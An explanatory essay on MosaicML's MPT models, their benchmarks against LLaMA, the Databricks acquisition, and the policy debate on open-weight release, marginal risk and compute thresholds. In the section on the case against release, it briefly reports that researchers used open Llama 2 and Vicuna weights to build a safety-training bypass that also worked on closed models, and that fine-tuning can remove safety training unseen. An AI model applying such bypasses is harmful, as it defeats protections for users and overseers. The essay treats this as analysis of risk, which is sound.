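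Meta retested both MPT models for the Llama 2 paper. Each row below shows the result for one benchmark or the average of several. Meta calls LLaMA-30B the 33B model because it has 32.5 billion parameters.

| Area | MPT-7B | LLaMA-7B | MPT-30B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 20.5 | 14.1 | 28.9 | 18.9 | 26.0 |
| Common sense | 57.4 | 60.8 | 64.9 | 66.1 | 70.0 |
| World knowledge | 41.0 | 46.2 | 50.0 | 52.6 | 58.4 |
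| Reading | 57.5 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 62.3 | 67.6 |
| Mathematics | 4.9 | 6.95 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 21.4 |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 26.8 | 35.1 | 46.9 | 46.9 | 57.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 31.0 | 30.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 39.8 |
| AGI Eval (exam questions) | 23.5 | 23.9 | 33.8 | 33.9 | 41.7 |

In Meta's tests, MPT-7B leads LLaMA-7B in two of the eight areas, and MPT-30B leads LLaMA-33B only in code. Meta had an interest in the outcome, but it used the published score for an MPT model whenever that was better than its own result. *BTLM-3B-8K* (2023), another group's paper on a smaller rival model, reports similar results for MPT-7B. On MMLU, where guessing would give 25, MPT-7B scores 28.6 and LLaMA-7B 35.3. On programming problems, MPT-7B solves 15.4 percent at the first attempt and LLaMA-7B 12.1 percent.

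MosaicML's claim of equal quality therefore holds for code and roughly for reading, but not for knowledge. MPT-30B also trailed LLaMA-30B by more than "slightly", at least on MMLU and mathematics. In Meta's results, MPT-30B is closer to LLaMA-13B, which has less than half as many parameters and took about 40 percent as much compute to train.

The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single index, reached the same ranking. Epoch AI's *MPT-30B* gives the model 86 points, tied with LLaMA-13B. MPT-7B has 74 points. MPT-30B ranked 7th of the 13 models that Epoch AI tracks from the time of its release. It now ranks 232nd of 248, and the best model has 173 points.

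In June 2023, a business that chose MPT-30B over LLaMA to stay within the law gave up some quality, except in programming. It gave up far more by not paying for a closed model such as GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, for which Touvron and colleagues list MMLU scores of 70.0 and 86.4.

### Why MosaicML gave its models away

MosaicML sold computing time and software to companies that wanted to train their own models. Two former Intel executives, Naveen Rao and Hanlin Tang, founded it with Frankle and Michael Carbin, an MIT professor. On the day MPT-7B came out, Willison (2023) wrote in *Introducing MPT-7B* that the company was releasing the models "mainly to demonstrate" how cheap and powerful its training service was.

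Frankle largely agreed, calling MPT-7B "a demo in some sense". People on Twitter had doubted MosaicML's claims about low training costs, and one had asked to see proof. MosaicML answered them by publishing the model. The company had little to lose by doing so because, unlike OpenAI, it did not depend on selling access to one model. "We make our money off of helping people train better", Frankle told Latent Space.

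Frankle expected most customers to take the recipe and train on their own data, and very few to build on the released weights. Replit, which makes a programming tool, had done this before MPT-7B was out. It asked for a 3-billion-parameter code model at short notice, and MosaicML's platform trained one in three days. Navan, a travel and expenses company, was building on the MPT models, according to the press release *MosaicML Releases Open-Source MPT-30B LLMs, Trained on H100s to Power Generative AI* (AIwire, 2023).

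MosaicML also ran the Instruct models for customers who did not want to manage chips. It charged half a cent per 1,000 tokens for MPT-30B-Instruct, which it said was a quarter to a sixth of the price of comparable OpenAI models. Frankle had not wanted to enter this business, but customers kept asking for it.

By late June people had downloaded the MPT-7B models more than 3.3 million times, though downloads measure attention more than use. MosaicML's income was still small; its customers had committed to pay about $20 million a year.

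### The sale to Databricks

Rao, MosaicML's chief executive, met Ali Ghodsi of Databricks at an AI conference in San Francisco on 30 March 2023. Beltran (2023) reports in *The inside story of how one of the biggest A.I. deals* that merger talks began with a video call on 10 May, five days after the MPT-7B release. Ghodsi signed a term sheet on 29 May, more than three weeks before MPT-30B came out. The companies announced the deal on 26 June and completed it in the third week of July, when MosaicML's 62 employees joined Databricks.

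Ghodsi explained the purchase more by MosaicML's training service than by the MPT models. Large customers kept saying that they wanted to own their models and keep their data private, and when Databricks asked them who did this well, they named MosaicML (ITPro's *What Databricks’ AI acquisition spree tells us about the future*). For Dolly, Databricks had only fine-tuned other groups' base models, while MosaicML could train one from scratch and sell that service to others.

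Databricks (2023) valued the deal at about $1.3 billion, including payments to keep employees from leaving. This was almost six times MosaicML's last valuation of $222 million and 65 times its annual recurring revenue.

The Information argued that the real price was much lower. Databricks paid in its own stock, valued at the share price from its 2021 funding round, which had valued the company at $38 billion. Start-up valuations had fallen sharply since then. If a Databricks share was now worth half as much, MosaicML's owners had received about $650 million, or 32.5 times revenue. That multiple was still high, since software companies outside AI were selling for less than ten times the next year's revenue.

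The halving was a guess, because Databricks shares were not publicly traded. In September 2023 Databricks sold new shares at a valuation of $43 billion, which suggests that the stock was worth close to the full $1.3 billion by then. MosaicML's investors, who had put in $64 million, still could not cash out. They would probably have to wait until Databricks went public or found a buyer (Beltran, 2023, *Databricks says it’s buying MosaicML in a bid to ‘democratize A.I.’*).

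### Llama 2 and DBRX

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, the week the sale closed. It came in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and was free for research and commercial use (Meta, 2023), so companies no longer had to avoid Meta's models to stay within the law. In Meta's tests, the 13-billion-parameter version beat MPT-30B, released less than four weeks earlier, in every area except code. It also used less training compute, at 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP.

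Llama 2's licence was still not permissive. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in June 2023 had to ask for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. This affected only a handful of very large companies, but a second condition affected many more. It barred everyone from using Llama 2 or its output "to improve any other large language model", so a company could sell a chatbot built on Llama 2 but could not use the model to write training examples for MPT. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Fortune (2023) that Llama 2 was "not a fully open source system".

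Databricks adopted similar terms for its next model, DBRX, which it released in March 2024. The former MosaicML team helped build it. DBRX has 132 billion parameters and uses 36 billion of them for each token. The Databricks Open Model License allows commercial use but has the same threshold of 700 million users and the same ban on improving other language models. A year earlier, Databricks had made Dolly 2.0 to avoid a comparable ban in OpenAI's terms.

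Databricks has since relied less on its own models. In 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to offer their closed models to its customers, and it reported that its AI products were bringing in more than $1 billion a year. Together continued to work with open data and models. In October 2023 it released a second RedPajama dataset with about 30 trillion tokens of web text, and its main business became renting out chips and running open models, most of which other companies had trained.

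## What the releases meant for the debate on open weights and safety

Databricks presented Dolly 2.0 as good for AI safety as well as for business. KMWorld's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, a powerful and open large language model* reported that the company wanted a broad community, not just a few large companies, to deal with bias, accountability and safety. Frankle, MosaicML's chief scientist, took a similar view when MPT-7B came out. He credited the rapid progress of deep learning to openness and wrote that "the big labs may have stopped sharing" but that MosaicML would continue.

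US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), were more worried and wrote to Meta about the LLaMA leak on 6 June 2023.

### The senators' letter and the replies

Blumenthal and Hawley expected people to use LLaMA for spam, fraud, malware and harassment. In their comparison, ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the sender pretends to be the reader's son and asks for money, while LLaMA wrote it. The senators argued that a company can update a model on its own servers when people abuse it, but that criminals can keep using a published model whatever its maker does.

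They also accepted much of Databricks' case, writing that access to the full model allows research and testing that closed systems make harder, and that concentrating AI in a few companies could stifle competition. They asked Meta nine questions, including what risk assessment it had done and whether it had considered an API, which lets people use a model without downloading it. They did not ask Meta to stop releasing models, and they did not mention Dolly 2.0, RedPajama or MPT.

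Vipul Ved Prakash, Together's chief executive, called the senators' letter to Meta a "misguided attempt at limiting access to a new technology" in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. Prakash, who had helped build a widely used anti-spam system, said that spammers had much cheaper tools than language models. His argument applies better to bulk spam than to the senators' own example, a scam aimed at one family. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that language models can write convincing scam emails for specific people at negligible cost.

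Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat that releasing LLaMA was not an unacceptable risk, because the model was smaller and less capable than the largest closed models. He favored regulating use of the technology rather than access to it.

Meta did not change course. Later in June, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* described plans for a commercial version, and in July Meta released Llama 2.

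### What changed when release was deliberate

Meta had tried to choose who got LLaMA, whereas MosaicML and Databricks let anyone download their models under the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, which set no limits on use. For example, using MPT-7B to run a scam would break fraud law without breaching MosaicML's licence.

Permitting commercial use probably made little difference to determined criminals. Seger and colleagues leave licences out of their analysis because a developer can hardly track breaches once a model is free to download, and people who intend serious harm will ignore the terms.

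The license mattered more to developers who wanted to build openly on MPT, because they could do so without worrying about a takedown notice. They soon did. By the time MPT-30B came out, Databricks could cite a version of MPT-7B that handled images, another that ran efficiently on Apple computers, and a program for running a chatbot on a laptop. Such tools make a model easier to use for both good and bad purposes.

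Deliberate release also left it unclear who was responsible for safety. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that no settled norms exist for dividing this responsibility between an open model's developer and its users. MosaicML left most of it to users. Meta released Llama 2 with an acceptable use policy and a responsible use guide, but had no reliable way to enforce either.

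### How much time restriction buys

Manning also doubted that withholding LLaMA would have slowed the spread of language models much, since others were releasing comparable ones. MPT-7B offers a test of this argument. MosaicML released it 70 days after Meta announced LLaMA and reported that it matched LLaMA-7B, the smallest LLaMA model, though Meta's later tests only partly confirmed this. MosaicML trained MPT-7B from scratch, without the leaked weights, so the public would have had a model of roughly similar ability even if LLaMA had never leaked.

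But a team that started from nothing on the day of Meta's announcement would have needed much longer than 70 days to copy the model. Databricks says the team built the MPT-7B models in a few weeks, but the same post describes two years of work on the software and infrastructure behind them.

Meta had also published much of its method for training LLaMA, and MosaicML trained MPT partly on RedPajama, Together's copy of the LLaMA data. A developer that kept both its methods and its weights secret might have held its lead longer.

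Finally, MPT-7B was small. Its final training run cost about $200,000, and MosaicML never matched the larger LLaMA models on all measures. Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of a leading model at $10 million to $100 million in 2023 and cite a projection of $1 billion to $10 billion in the coming years. Few organizations could afford that. But the cost of matching an older model falls quickly. The same paper cites estimates that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 and that an equally powerful model would have cost $450,000 by September 2022.

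When one developer withholds a model, the public has to wait until another developer with enough money decides to publish a similar one. In spring 2023 many organizations could afford to train a model like LLaMA-7B, so Meta's restriction could not have stayed effective for long. For the most expensive models, the wait depends on what a few companies and governments decide.

### The case against release

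Seger and colleagues name RedPajama, Together and Mosaic among the groups that had chosen to publish large models, and they mention Dolly in a discussion of what "open-source" means. They are concerned about future models that match or exceed people at many cognitive tasks and could help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. For some of these models, they expect the risks of publishing the weights to outweigh the benefits. They do not claim that any existing model was too dangerous to release.

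Critics' main objection to open weights is that nobody can undo a release. If a published model has a dangerous flaw, the developer can offer a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Users of ordinary software usually want such an update because it protects them. But a safety update to a language model often removes something the model could do, so people who want that ability have a reason to keep the old version.

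Kapoor and colleagues agree that a developer cannot recall weights, but they judge a release by how much harm it adds beyond what people could already do. Closed weights can also leak, as LLaMA's did, and Seger and colleagues expect such leaks to be frequent because the files are small and easy to share. This risk weakens the contrast between open and closed models, but it is also a reason to improve security.

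Developers also cannot see how people use a downloaded model. A company that offers a model through an API can look for abuse, block accounts and inspect customers' fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training, and the developer of an open-weight model will not know that this has happened. Kapoor and colleagues reply that monitoring also has limits. A request to find security flaws in a program can look the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker. They add that many people run open models through hosting companies, including Together, which know what models their customers use and could help developers with monitoring.

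Publishing ordinary software often helps defenders more than attackers, because many people look for flaws and a fix usually solves the problem completely. Seger and colleagues doubt that this holds for advanced AI, because researchers often do not know why a model misbehaves and their fixes tend to be partial. Open weights can also help people attack other companies' models. Researchers used the weights of Llama 2 and Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA, to develop a way around safety training that also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative, since the balance between helping defenders and helping attackers will differ from model to model.

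Another worry is that developers who get used to releasing weak models openly will do the same with strong ones. Seger and colleagues do not quite make this argument, but they describe openness as a deeply held value among many AI developers and want rules for release in place before more capable models arrive. What the spring 2023 companies did later is mixed evidence. Together kept working with open models, but Databricks moved on to a stricter licence and to other companies' closed models.

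### The case for release

Kapoor and colleagues include researchers from Stanford and Princeton and people from EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Meta, which all publish models. On power, they argue that the developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may do, while open weights let others make different choices. Open weights also let more companies compete in building products.

Seger and colleagues only partly accept this. Outsiders can adapt a published model, but few have the money and chips to train the next one. The original developer can also put outsiders' improvements into its own products and hire people who already know its tools. Publishing MPT-7B helped MosaicML, which used it to advertise its training service.

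The argument that open weights help scrutiny and research is stronger. Some research requires looking inside a model or changing it, which few APIs allow. Companies also retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment on them. Seger and colleagues propose giving selected researchers special access and having outside auditors test models before release, but they concede that a company could choose friendly auditors and steer research through the permissions it grants. Downloadable weights avoid this problem. However, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, finding where a model's biases came from also requires the training data. Dolly 2.0 and MPT were unusually useful for this because their makers had described the data in detail.

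Supporters of release often argue that its marginal risk, the harm a released model adds to what people could already do with existing tools, is low. To assess this risk, Kapoor and colleagues first name a specific threat and the people likely to carry it out. They then ask how much of that harm already occurs, what defences exist, what evidence there is that open models add to it, and how easily people could add new defences. Finally, they state their uncertainties and assumptions.

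They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, found six incomplete, and then assessed two threats themselves. They rated the marginal risk of open models as low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and there was no known case of a successful attack of this kind using an open model. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, and good defences hard to find. That second finding concerns image generators, so it does not apply to Dolly 2.0 or MPT.

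Kapoor and colleagues found too little evidence to judge most threats, which is different from finding that the risk is low. Marginal risk also has a weakness as a guide to policy, because total risk could grow a great deal over a long series of releases even if no single release added much. When MosaicML released MPT-7B, anyone could already download the leaked LLaMA, so MPT-7B added very little risk, and the same reasoning would then justify releasing the next, slightly better model.

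### Safety measures and test results

MosaicML warned in the MPT-7B model card that the model could produce false, lewd, biased or offensive text. The company advised against deploying it without fine-tuning, or letting the public talk to it without further guardrails. MosaicML adapted these warnings from the card for an EleutherAI model, and reported no tests for misuse in its own card.

MPT-7B-Instruct had somewhat more protection. Its training data included examples from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collection, which made the dataset four times as large as the Dolly records alone. According to Databricks, MosaicML added them because it wanted more data under a commercial licence. It did not give safety as a reason.

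Meta tested the MPT models for the Llama 2 paper. One test, TruthfulQA, asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and Meta counted the answers that were both true and informative. The other, ToxiGen, measures how often a model produces hateful or toxic text about different groups of people. Touvron and colleagues report these results:

| Model | True and informative answers (%) | Toxic outputs (%) |
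|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 27.4 | 23.0 |
| MPT-7B | 29.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.3 | 21.3 |
| LLaMA-33B | 44.2 | 22.6 |
| MPT-30B | 35.3 | 22.6 |
| MPT-7B-Instruct | 30.0 | 16.3 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 57.0 | 0.0 |
| ChatGPT | 78.5 | 0.2 |

The MPT base models were about as toxic as LLaMA, and MPT-30B was less truthful than the LLaMA model of similar size. Instruction tuning cut MPT-7B's toxic outputs by about a quarter and barely changed its truthfulness. Meta trained Llama 2-Chat specifically for safety, and its toxic outputs fell to almost nothing. So a developer of open weights could have reduced toxic outputs much more than MosaicML did, at least for people who used the model as released.

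Meta also had people judge answers to 1,351 single requests and 623 longer conversations that its staff had designed to draw out unsafe replies. Three people rated each answer on a five-point scale, and an answer counted as a violation if at least two of them gave it one of the two lowest ratings. Llama 2-Chat did as well as or better than the other models, ChatGPT and Falcon came next, and MPT and Vicuna had more violations. The test favoured Meta's model because Meta wrote the prompts around the risk categories it had used in Llama 2-Chat's safety training.

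Neither test shows whether MPT could have substantially helped a criminal. Meta had more than 350 people, including experts in cybersecurity and election fraud, try to provoke harmful behaviour from Llama 2, and checked separately whether it could help produce weapons. Touvron and colleagues describe the weapons findings as marginal. MPT-30B was no better than Llama 2 outside programming, so it probably would not have helped much with weapons either, though this is inferred from another model's results.

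### Compute thresholds and policy

Later rules on powerful models would not have treated MPT-30B as especially risky. MosaicML used 1.89 × 10²³ FLOP to train it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting duties for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about 530 times as much. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 53 times MPT-30B's total.

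Training compute is a rough guide to danger. If the compute needed to match an older model's abilities keeps falling, a fixed compute threshold will miss models that it would once have covered.

Biden's order also asked the Commerce Department for a report on open weights. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA (2024), published it in July 2024 after considering whether to restrict open weights, monitor them or simply promote them. NTIA's *Policy Approaches Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict them "at this time" but to collect evidence and be ready to respond to specific risks.

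NTIA acknowledged that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). The agency also warned in its *Open Model Weights Report* that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after a dangerous model had been released. Since nobody can recall released weights, this is a serious problem for a policy of monitoring risks and responding to them.

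The United States has kept to this approach so far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in summer 2026 and decided against it. The EU exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk.

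There is little sign that Dolly 2.0, RedPajama or MPT shaped any of these policies. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture for a Harvard course on AI safety, includes a timeline of important open-weight models that goes straight from LLaMA in February 2023 to Llama 2 in July.

### Open and closed models in 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. In September, Mozilla had estimated the gap at about four months.

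The 93 days mean something different from the 70 between LLaMA and MPT-7B, because MPT-7B had caught up with a small model at a time when the best closed models were far ahead of anything a business could download. Kimi K3.1 Pro is three months behind the best closed models on public offer. Manning's defence of LLaMA, that it was much weaker than the leading models, no longer applies to the best open models. For the same reason, the warning from Seger and colleagues about future models has become more relevant.

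The argument that restricting models gains little time now looks stronger, though a three-month delay can still be useful. When Kapoor and colleagues rated the risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* supported this assumption. Defenders who can use the best closed models have about half a year to find and fix flaws before anyone can download an equally capable model. But the leading open model in that comparison was GLM-5.3, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so the gap may since have narrowed.

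The argument that open releases let outsiders scrutinize models has become weaker in one respect. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Outsiders can test these models but know less about how the developers made them than they knew about MPT-7B.

Any single country also has less control over open models than it had in 2023. After the senators' letter, William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, asked VentureBeat what the US government could do about a strong open model from the United Arab Emirates. Today the best open-weight model is Chinese, and Raschka puts the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the closed models. An American ban on publishing weights could have stopped Ergo, but the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro would still be available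 to download.
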